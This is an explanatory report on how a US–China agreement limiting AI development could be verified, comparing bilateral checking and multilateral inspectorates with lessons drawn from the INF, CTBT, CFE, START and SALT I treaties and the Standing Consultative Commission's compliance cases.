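# Bilateral and multilateral ways of verifying a US–China agreement on AI

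## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what verification would add

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence about what a party is doing and using it to judge whether the party is complying with an agreement. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know whether the other was complying. The two governments could check each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, or they could have an international body receive accusations, investigate them and report its findings.

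As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and to open a channel for incidents. One American official has described a further understanding about military decisions, but it appears in no published text. None of this limits what either country may build, so there is not yet anything to verify. Still, the way the two governments handled these small promises, including who wrote what down and in which words, is some evidence of how they would handle a larger one.

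### What the governments have put in writing

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its summer 2026 briefing, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society still counted the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks ended when the American administration changed. Asia Society blames their staffing, because the participants were generalist diplomats and White House officials who had neither technical capacity nor authority over advanced models.

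Talks resumed with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The ministry gave no details of the dialogue's scope. The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI, so for some months only the Chinese side had recorded the dialogue in writing.

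That changed when Xi paid a state visit to the United States on 23–25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the results in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). On AI, the two documents match almost word for word. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and provide for a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The small difference in timing hardly matters, since Beijing put the next exchange in November and Washington put it "by November".

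The two governments use different names for the subject. Washington wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and added that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Beijing wrote of an "AI Dialogue", and its list has no item about terminology. The Chinese foreign ministry later said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline*, but stopped short of adopting the term. American statements use SI to mean AI, so the difference is harmless in a dialogue, but it could cause serious problems in an agreement with limits, where the defined term determines what the limits cover. One reader might think a rule about "super intelligence" applies to a handful of future systems, while another might think it applies to models already on sale.

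The incident channel also lacks detail. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not define an incident, though American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was also unclear what each side would notify the other about. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that there was still no public statement identifying who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

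None of these official texts contains the words "verification", "inspection" or "monitoring". The closest they come to arms control is a statement, in the White House's September fact sheet but not in Beijing's list, that Trump advocated three-way arms control negotiations with Russia and China.

### What officials have reported orally

Most of the rest comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade negotiations that the dialogue grew out of. During the May summit he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, mainly to keep powerful models from non-state actors, as TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Neither government's September list includes that aim.

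On 10 November Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quoted him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". The channel would let either government alert the other directly to serious incidents. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

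The exchange of testing practices comes closest to verification. If both governments tested models in the same way, they could at least argue about the same measurements. But sharing methods would not oblige either government to share its results, and Bessent did not suggest that either side would test the other's models.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year and lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, citing the official Xinhua agency, reported that Xi called on the two countries to guard together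 against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The newspaper did not report a session of the dialogue due that month.

The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. Reuters reported the interview in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), published by AsiaOne. According to VOA, the American government broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. Xi's remark about human control, as Global Times reported it, is much more general and does not mention military decisions.

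The understanding Bessent described is probably real. It extends what Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, and Chinese scholars had been proposing for months to build on Lima. But its scope is unclear. Within one interview, Bessent described it as covering "any military decisions that SI makes", then as a ban on autonomy in "major military actions", then as a rule that no major operation should start without a human. A targeting system that picks out one vehicle under fire would violate the widest version but might be allowed under the narrowest. Until the two governments write the commitment down, neither can tell what to look for when checking the other's compliance.

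Trump and Xi should next meet at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time this year. Reuters expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, and mentioned no AI items. Stan reported that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and quoted Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Before the September summit, Trump wrote about super intelligence that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

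These statements suggest that any limit is unlikely soon, especially one enforced by an international inspectorate. They aren't conclusive, because American positions on arms control have changed with administrations before, and VOA also quoted a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

Chinese experts have different reservations. *China-US launch AI dialogue* collected several of them, noting that they are not official policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping framework is unrealistic and prefers narrow subjects where both sides share the risk. She worries, among other things, that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An incident channel could help in such a case. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and writes that China would not accept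 being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States alone defines.

### What verification would add

An incident channel relies on the sender to report honestly. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Beijing would decide whether the event was serious, whether to call Washington and how much to tell. That is a sensible design for avoiding a misunderstanding, since a government that fears one wants to explain itself. A limit on development creates the opposite incentive, because a government that has broken the limit gains by staying quiet. Even a government that has kept the limit can't prove it with a statement alone. Verification is meant to help that government show its compliance as much as to help the other side detect violations.

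It helps to take one plain promise: neither country will allow anyone to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. (Training is the process that fits a model to its data, an operation is a single addition or multiplication, and the figure is only an illustration.) The computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, for a total of 4 × 10^19. A run that uses all of them crosses the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

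Monitoring means finding out those quantities. A satellite photograph might show the building and its power supply, and an analyst could use these to estimate how many chips it holds. But the photograph would not show whether the chips were used that month for one forbidden run or for answering customers' questions. Any proposed limit would face this difficulty of observing AI work from outside.

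Better monitoring doesn't remove the need to judge compliance. Suppose monitors establish beyond doubt that a company trained a model for 25 days, stopped, and a month later trained the same model for ten more days on new data. Each period is under the limit, but together they exceed it by about a fifth. Whether the company broke the rule depends on whether the agreement counts this as one run or two. Someone has to interpret the text and decide, and the accused government will want a say in who does.

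Once one government finds a violation, it has to decide how to respond. It might ask for an explanation in private, make the accusation public, impose sanctions, take the matter to the UN Security Council or stop observing the limit too. Strictly speaking, this decision lies outside verification. A government can be certain of a violation and do nothing because it wants a trade deal more, and it can respond harshly on weak evidence. But a party that expects no response has little reason to fear being caught, so an arrangement that stops at the finding is incomplete.

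The verification architecture is the choice of who monitors, who judges and who responds. People who discuss verification often treat these three acts as one, which makes it hard to see how two arrangements differ. For example, one institution might monitor and another judge, while governments decide how to respond.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensors that it uses to check another state's compliance. An inspectorate is an international organisation whose own staff inspect sites and report their findings to member states. A tip is information from a state, usually from its intelligence services, that points an inspectorate to a possible violation.

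According to Asia Society's briefing, neither government is well placed to do this work today, because both have an "expertise-authority gap". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has most of the US government's skill in testing advanced models, but its arrangements with the laboratories are voluntary and it cannot stop a release. The US security agencies have the authority but much less of the skill. China has no clearly empowered evaluator of advanced models either. Asia Society therefore expects a process of at least one to two years, ending in layers of technical exchanges and modest confidence-building measures rather than a single arms control treaty. Verification would require both the authority to gain access and the expertise to tell one training run from two.

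### Two tests for an arrangement

If the limit existed and both governments had the people to check it, the choice between mutual checking and an inspectorate would depend heavily on two properties.

Tolerance of intelligence asymmetry is an arrangement's ability to keep working when one party can consistently find out much more about the other, by its own means, than the other can about it. In the example above, suppose one government regularly learned what its rival's data centres were running, while the rival could see little more than buildings. The better-informed government could catch violations but might be unable to prove them without exposing its sources. The other would face accusations it could not test and would have to keep its own promise without knowing whether its rival did, so it might reasonably refuse to sign.

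Assurance for third states is the degree to which countries other than the United States and China have grounds to believe the result, whether or not they join the agreement. Cai argues that the governance of AI cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. Excluding other countries would also create a practical problem, whatever one thinks of her politics. If Washington accused Beijing of an illegal training run and Beijing denied it, a government in Jakarta or Brasília would have to decide whether to join in sanctions or whether to keep its own limit. The incident channel agreed in September would not help it, because the channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

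## What makes a verification arrangement bilateral or multilateral

Verification can be divided into five functions, defined by who collects the evidence, who holds it, who judges it, who hears disputes and who learns the result. These do not include responding to a violation. In a bilateral arrangement the two rivals perform all five functions themselves, while in a multilateral arrangement an organisation with a wider membership performs them. This distinction is more useful than the number of countries that signed the agreement, because a government outside the dispute would want to know who had gathered the evidence of a violation and who had decided it was good enough. It could learn little about either from the number of signatories.

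Two treaties are nearly pure examples, one bilateral and one multilateral. The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. It relied on party-on-party inspection, in which one party's officials inspect the other's sites without international staff. It also set up a consultative commission, a standing body where the parties discuss compliance questions with no independent judge. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions and gives most of the checking to a new organisation in Vienna. Its column in the table follows the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996).

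| Function | Bilateral: INF Treaty, as signed in 1987 | Multilateral: nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Who collects the evidence? | Each government, with its own inspectors and satellites | Monitoring stations that host states run under the secretariat's authority, and the organisation's inspectors |
| Who holds it? | Each government keeps its own | The secretariat's International Data Centre |
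| Who judges it? | Each government, for itself | An Executive Council of 51 member states |
| Who hears disputes? | A commission of the two parties | The Executive Council, and above it a conference of all members |
| Who learns the result? | The two governments, and anyone they choose to tell | The member states, which also have access to the stored data |

Governments still do much of the work in multilateral verification. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the secretariat's staff analyse the data and may not take instructions from any state, but accusations go to a council of 51 states, which the treaty's members elect by region. Most decisions of substance need a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. An accused state with a seat could vote against a decision but could not block it alone. The council has never handled a real accusation because the treaty has not entered into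 force.

Suppose the company in the earlier example, which split its training into two periods that were each under the limit, is Chinese. Under the bilateral arrangement, American analysts would work out the dates and American officials would decide that the two periods count as one run. Chinese officials would hear the complaint in the commission and probably disagree, and no third party could settle the disagreement. Under the multilateral arrangement, the organisation's staff would report the dates to a council, which would vote on how to read the rule. The vote might be wrong or political, but it would produce one answer, and other members would have seen the evidence for it.

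### Why counting members does not work

In July 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and under the 1992 Lisbon Protocol Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan replaced it as parties. The treaty then had five parties instead of two, but national officials still carried out the inspections and each government still judged compliance for itself.

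Inspections under the INF Treaty spread to more countries in much the same way. Congress's findings in the U.S. Code, *§ 2595. Findings*, list American inspections under the treaty in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, as well as in Germany and the Czech Republic. The On-Site Inspection Agency, which the American government set up in 1988, carried out the treaty's inspection provisions for the United States. No outside party was added to judge compliance as inspectors visited more countries.

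The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* is harder to classify because it had many members from the start but created no inspectorate. It limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and similar equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. Twenty-two states signed it in November 1990, and after the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia broke up it had 30 members, by NATO's count. Article XIV gave each member the right to inspect and the duty to accept inspections. Members also sent one another information about their forces, but under Article XIII, receiving a figure did not mean accepting it.

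Disputes went to a Joint Consultative Group, where any member could put any issue concerning the treaty on the agenda. The group decided by consensus, which Article XVI defined as the absence of any objection. An accused member could therefore block a ruling against it, just as either party could in a two-party commission.

The treaty also kept a two-sided structure, despite having many members. The official British text (FCDO, 1993) divides the members into two groups, one of which consisted of the states that had signed the Warsaw Treaty, the treaty that founded the Soviet-led alliance. Members could not inspect their own allies as a way of evading verification. That rule made sense because each state had to accept only a set number of inspections, so inspections by allies could have used up some that the other side needed.

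The conventional forces treaty falls between bilateral and multilateral on the five functions. Its members collected and judged information much as two rivals would, but the whole membership took part in hearing disputes and learned the results. A small member such as Denmark or Hungary was better placed than an outsider because it could inspect for itself, or join another state's team, without relying on an American or Soviet account. This assurance requires competent inspectors, which would be harder to find for an AI agreement because many armies can count tanks but far fewer governments have people who could tell one long training run from two short ones.

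Wide membership did not keep the treaty working either. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and the NATO members then suspended theirs, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and other security threats.

### Inspectors in 99 treaty mechanisms

The pattern across other treaties is clearer, though it explains less than it first seems. The Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies nuclear disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden, maintains a database of arms control agreements since 1817, described in its *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days working with the data and asking what it implied for AI.

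*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is one arrangement for checking, and a treaty can contain several. The post classes treaties as bilateral or multilateral by their parties, then separates party-on-party inspectors from institutional ones. Institutional inspectors work for an organisation that the treaty creates or for an existing one, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

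Bilateral treaties used party-on-party inspectors 95% of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9% of the time, while multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time. *Who Watches?*, by a second team (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues), gives some of the counts behind these percentages. It covers the same 99 mechanisms, although it puts the number of agreements at 31. Of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, 58 were party-on-party and three used an institution, so institutional inspection between two countries is rare but has precedents. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, a slight majority (53%) also left inspection to the parties, while 26% used a body that the treaty had created and 21% used an outside body.

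Institutional and party-on-party inspectors also did different work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors. Their examples include the IAEA's cameras and seals at declared sites and the test ban organisation's network of 337 facilities. Chennery and colleagues found that institutional bodies made up only 21% of all mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, which are checks that follow an accusation. Institutions tended to get access to whole areas, while party-on-party inspectors got deeper access to particular items.

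These figures do not establish that institutions are better at continuous monitoring and at handling accusations, though they may be. Both teams counted what treaties provide for, so a right to inspect counts the same whether states used it every month or never. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to invoke challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a great power as its patron. Measuring success would require knowing how many violations took place, including those that nobody caught. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) addresses success more directly by reviewing the implementation and track record of verification under three types of nuclear agreement.

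There is also a simpler explanation for who uses institutional inspectors. If each of *n* members wants the right to inspect every other, the treaty has to provide for

*n* × (*n* − 1)

inspecting relationships. For two members that makes 2, for 30 it makes 870 and for 100 it makes 9,900. Large treaties need a common inspectorate partly because the alternative is unmanageable, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out. A treaty between the United States and China alone would not have this problem. The case for giving it an inspectorate would have to rest on something else, such as findings that other countries find harder to dismiss as one rival's propaganda.

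The sample is also limited to agreements that states were willing to make. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that many agreements fail because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose the monitored state to its rival. If so, the database leaves out the most difficult cases. A US–China limit on AI might well be one of them, and the design that suited the treaties that states signed might not suit it.

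The samples are also small, with about 21 institutional mechanisms and 78 party-on-party ones, judging from the percentages. For example, if 7 of the 21 and 3 of the 78 used remote monitoring, the institutional rate would be 8.7 times as high. If one more party-on-party mechanism used it, the ratio would fall to 6.5. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent observations, because negotiators who choose one kind of inspector for a treaty are likely to use the same kind throughout.

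By contrast, a third team from the same event gave its highest scores to bilateral treaties. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by its US–Russian successor, New START, at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The highest multilateral score they report is 48.82, for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no negotiated verification protocol, scored 18.82.

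These scores depend on how Wan and colleagues weighted the criteria. They gave the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and less to whether the inspectors were independent. Giving independence more weight would raise the scores of treaties with an inspectorate, and the team built a tool that lets readers change the weights. Like the other two teams, they scored provisions rather than measuring results.

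They attribute the high bilateral scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal incentive and capability to demand rigorous checks from each other. If that is right, the best bilateral treaties came from a condition that intelligence asymmetry would remove. It would be risky to expect the same provisions to work as well in an agreement between the US and China, whose intelligence capabilities are unequal.

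The teams also give different advice. Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight between governments and laboratories while preparing an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. Both recommendations fit the same 99 mechanisms, which suggests that the disagreement comes more from the teams' views about what AI needs than from the data.

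### Whether only bilateral treaties protect national technical means

Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses in the dataset against interfering with national technical means come from bilateral agreements, as do all seven bans on concealment. They add that a multilateral AI treaty that does not obstruct such means "would be novel". Both counts can be checked against the treaty texts.

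Some multilateral treaties also let members verify compliance by national technical means. Article IV of the test ban treaty, in the text from the Centre for International Law, allows every member to use information from these means, provided it does so consistently with international law and respect for sovereignty, and forbids members to interfere with them. Article XV of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* gives members a right to use national or multinational technical means, and prohibits both interference and concealment that impedes verification. Both treaties fall within the period that the dataset covers. The provisions were not obscure. *Verification of the CFE Treaty* (Koulik and Kokoski, 1991) devoted a chapter to national and multinational technical means less than a year after the signing.

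The mistake may come partly from how the Centre's coders classified clauses. The test ban treaty's list of four verification elements omits national technical means, so a coder who worked from the list could miss the later paragraphs that cover them. According to *Article IV*, an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' site, leaving these means off the list does not imply that states cannot use them. The mistake about the conventional forces treaty is harder to explain, because that treaty devotes a whole article to national technical means.

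The correction matters for AI because the government with better satellites and interception will want to keep using them, whoever else inspects. Negotiators have two different multilateral precedents for allowing this. Under the test ban wording, a satellite photograph of a data centre would plainly qualify. Material from a hacked company network might well be a better source for AI, but it might not qualify, because the accused state could say that the hacking violated its sovereignty.

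The conventional forces treaty goes further by banning concealment, but it exempts cover that is part of normal training, maintenance or operations. The same exemption would cause problems for a limit on AI, because either government could defend putting data centres under roofs and encrypting their traffic as normal operations, even if these practices also hid a forbidden training run. Operators already encrypt traffic to keep out thieves and competitors.

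## How two rivals check each other: national technical means and consultative commissions

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow. The Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against long-range ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for such missiles and capped the number of launchers on submarines. Officials called the pair SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

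Neither agreement let one country's inspectors enter the other, so each government had to rely on what it could see from outside and what its rival chose to tell it.

### The right to watch

Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each party uses the national technical means "at its disposal" to check compliance, in ways consistent with international law. Neither party may interfere with the other's means when they are used lawfully. This protects satellites in orbit but not spy planes that cross the border without permission. The right to use these means does not guarantee that both parties can monitor each other equally well.

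The same article bans deliberate concealment that impedes verification, but neither side has to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The Interim Agreement has matching provisions. So a government could keep the roof on a missile factory that had always had one, but it could not start hiding its silos. In early 1977 American analysts saw that the Soviet Union had spread a large net over a test silo. The United States objected. Soviet officials replied that the agreement did not apply to this activity, but they later removed the net.

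The treaty does not define "deliberate concealment". Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner on the body that handled compliance disputes, thought this was wise. He told senators that the other side will be tempted to design around a precise limit, and that general language leaves more room to challenge its conduct. His testimony appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing.

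Vague terms can also help the accused, as the United States found with the Soviet SS-19 missile. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet delegation refused to accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was heavy under the American definition. The United States complained but had to concede that the missile broke no agreed rule. The two governments did not agree on a definition until their next treaty, SALT II.

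Graybeal warned the senators that "silence does not mean agreement." An AI agreement could easily run into the same problem, because Beijing has not adopted Washington's term "super intelligence", so an American statement about what the term covers would not bind China.

### A commission with no power to rule

Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission and listed seven tasks for it. The commission was to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous", which let a government ask about something odd without calling it a violation. Each side could volunteer information to reassure the other. The commission would also work out procedures for dismantling weapons and consider amendments. Its tasks did not include deciding whether a party had broken the treaty, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes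 that it could not impose sanctions.

The commission was small and had no staff of its own. Each government appointed and paid for a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted. The commissioners took turns presiding. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, usually alternating between the Soviet mission and an annex of the American one. Either commissioner could call an extra session, and they could write to each other between sessions.

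The commission spent little of its time on complaints. Robert Buchheim, who succeeded Graybeal, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the "overwhelming preponderance" went on putting the agreements into practice. By July 1974, for example, the two sides had settled in detail how to take a missile silo out of service so that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. This routine work may have made complaints easier to handle, because the people handling them already knew each other and the equipment.

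The commission's rules required it to meet in private and allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed. Buchheim believed that privacy made the exchanges more candid. He said Soviet officials tolerated almost any language in a closed room, including the word "cheating", but reacted badly to hearing that word in public.

The two governments probably read the rule somewhat differently. According to Graybeal, the Americans had made clear while negotiating it that no commissioner could stop the United States from publishing what it wished. Washington released a paper on compliance in February 1978, and Moscow objected the following month.

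The minutes stayed secret for much longer. *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), an American record of a two-day meeting in June 1974, became public in December 2003, twelve years after the Soviet Union dissolved and more than a year after the ABM Treaty ended.

### How a suspicion became a complaint

On the American side, a complaint usually began with an intelligence report. Intelligence officers described what the Soviet Union was doing but did not decide whether it was a violation. A working group of officials from several agencies compared the report with the text of the agreements and prepared options. The President then decided whether to raise the matter, and the commissioner only carried out the instructions.

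Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether the government had any fixed criteria for choosing which cases to raise. Buchheim said that it tried not to endanger intelligence sources, bring up trivia or tie up satellites on questions that weren't worth it. Beyond that, the choice was ad hoc, and he thought it should be. The commission's record of cases therefore leaves out any suspicion that the President decided not to raise.

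The working group also had to decide how to describe what the Americans had seen. A senior intelligence officer sat with the delegation to advise on protecting sources. Graybeal said he knew of no case in which protecting sources had kept the United States from making its complaint. He also wanted Moscow to stay unsure how much Washington could see, because he thought this discouraged cheating.

The first complaints reached the commission in early 1975, at a special session that the United States had requested. By July 1979 the United States had raised eight issues and the Soviet Union six. The State Department's 14-page pamphlet *SALT one, compliance* (1978) gave the public its first official account of these exchanges. A July 1979 edition, which the Senate committee printed with its hearing, describes each case.

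### Silos, shelters and a radar

In 1973 the United States saw that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at several missile bases. The Interim Agreement prohibited new launchers for land-based long-range missiles, so silos meant to hold missiles would clearly have violated it. Soviet officials said the silos were hardened posts from which crews would control launches.

The Americans checked this explanation by continuing to watch the construction, and the discussions went on through 1975 and 1976. In early 1977 they accepted the explanation and closed the matter without any change at the bases, though they reserved the right to reopen it. The Soviet answer was useful because American analysts learned from it what to look for, and their own evidence then confirmed it.

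The Soviet Union's most serious complaint concerned shelters over American missile silos. Since 1962 the US Air Force had been putting shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over its Minuteman silos to keep the weather off during construction and modernisation. In 1973 it began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. Between four and twelve were in place at any time, each for ten days to four weeks.

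Soviet analysts could see the shelters from above but not the work underneath. Moscow called the shelters deliberate concealment, and Washington replied that they were there only because of the weather.

The United States had sheltered its silos for a decade before the agreement, so it could claim to be continuing a current practice. But the large shelters were new, and although missile crews had good reasons to want them, Soviet analysts could not see through them. Graybeal himself called this the only real and legitimate Soviet concern.

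In early 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half, while maintaining that it had always complied. They were still nearly twice as large as the biggest of the old ones, and the Soviet side said that they still obstructed verification. It raised the complaint again in November 1978, during the SALT II talks. By then Moscow also worried that it could not tell silos for single-warhead missiles from silos for multiple-warhead missiles. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two sides agreed in SALT II to ban any shelter over a silo that impeded verification.

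Soviet officials got what they had asked for, but it took years and a second negotiation. They got it without proving that the United States had intended to hide anything, which would have been very hard.

The third case shows how the commission could end an activity without learning its purpose. The ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving ordinary air-defence equipment the ability to counter long-range missiles, and from testing it "in an ABM mode". During 1973 and 1974, the United States observed Soviet missile tests and concluded that a radar from the SA-5 anti-aircraft system had probably tracked the missiles in flight.

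This could have been a first step towards turning the SA-5 into a missile defence, though the Soviet Union would have needed many more tests and visible changes to the rest of the system. The Soviets might instead have been using a good radar at the test range to measure their own missiles.

The Soviet side answered that it had tested no air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of radars for safety and measurement at test ranges. In April 1972 the Americans had announced that they too understood the rule to exempt radars used for those purposes. Graybeal recalled that the Soviet officials mentioned this statement, and he admitted that it "may have hurt us".

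Soon after the United States raised the issue, its analysts saw the radar activity stop. The Soviet Union never admitted doing anything wrong, and the Americans never established whether it had. Graybeal thought the case proved that two governments could discuss a sensitive matter without exposing intelligence sources. That seems right, but outsiders still had no way to tell whether the Soviet Union had stopped a violation or given up a harmless practice to end an argument.

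### What the record proves

Buchheim wrote to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that, for every American complaint, either the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or new information had removed the concern. Graybeal knew of only one clear Soviet violation, which was of the dismantling procedures. Early in 1976 the Soviet Union had failed to finish dismantling 41 old launchers on time. Soviet officials admitted this before the Americans brought it up, and agreed that no more submarines with replacement missiles would begin sea trials until the work was done.

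The two commissioners were defending their own work, and they testified while the Senate was considering SALT II, which would have given the commission more to do. Some of their answers remain classified. Critics gave a different account of the same years. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a paper the CIA released in 2010, described a "massive" Soviet effort at camouflage and concealment since 1972. The State Department agreed that concealment had increased substantially in 1974, but said the concealment had not prevented verification and was no longer expanding by early 1975.

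The number of complaints each side raised was a poor guide to who was complying. Buchheim said Soviet officials wanted both sides to face about the same number of questions, and would find something to ask whenever their own conduct drew too much attention. They asked, for example, about 177 American launchers for obsolete missiles. The United States had deactivated all of them by 1966 and had sold some of the silos. Graybeal thought Moscow had raised the subject partly to keep the number of questions even.

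### When satellites were not enough

Satellites missed things even when nobody was hiding them. In 1975 the Soviet Union was putting new missile submarines into service and had to scrap older launchers once the total on its submarines passed 740. American intelligence expected the Soviet delegation to report being six launchers over this threshold, but it reported being 23 over. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the senators that American analysts had checked and decided the Soviet number was right. The Soviet Union was still within the rules because it had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers.

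A rival's own figures are useful even to a government that doesn't trust them, because they give analysts a specific claim to check. Reporting false figures is also risky, because a government cannot be sure what the other side already knows.

Seeing inside buildings and vehicles was harder. A satellite can count silos, but it cannot show which missile a closed truck is carrying. The INF Treaty dealt with this by stationing inspectors at factory gates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah.

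This method, called portal monitoring, is relatively unintrusive for the host, because inspectors who watch what comes out of a factory don't need to see how its engineers work. But it works only if the inspectors know where the factory is and the banned product is too big to leave unnoticed. A missile is easily big enough, but a company can send a trained AI model out through a cable.

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, combined several of these methods. The two governments regularly exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces and notified each other of changes. Each could also inspect the other's forces a fixed number of times a year to check the declared figures. Disputes went to a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was much like its predecessor in Geneva.

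A quota sounds like a weak check, since most sites go uninspected in any given year. How weak it is depends on the scale of the cheating. Suppose a government declares *N* sites, gives false figures for *k* of them, and its rival inspects *n* sites chosen at random. The chance that the inspectors miss every false figure is

C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 50 sites and 10 inspections, a single false figure escapes 80% of the time. Five false figures all escape only about 31% of the time. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from New START.) A quota therefore works best against cheating on a large scale, which is usually the kind that matters militarily. The odds improve if satellites suggest where to look, and they get worse if the cheating takes place somewhere the government never declared.

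### Judging for oneself

Speed is usually the first argument for having rivals check each other directly. Neither has to convince an international staff or win a vote before confronting the other. Graybeal said that Soviet questions went by priority cable to the top of the American government the day they arrived, and he believed that Moscow treated American questions just as seriously.

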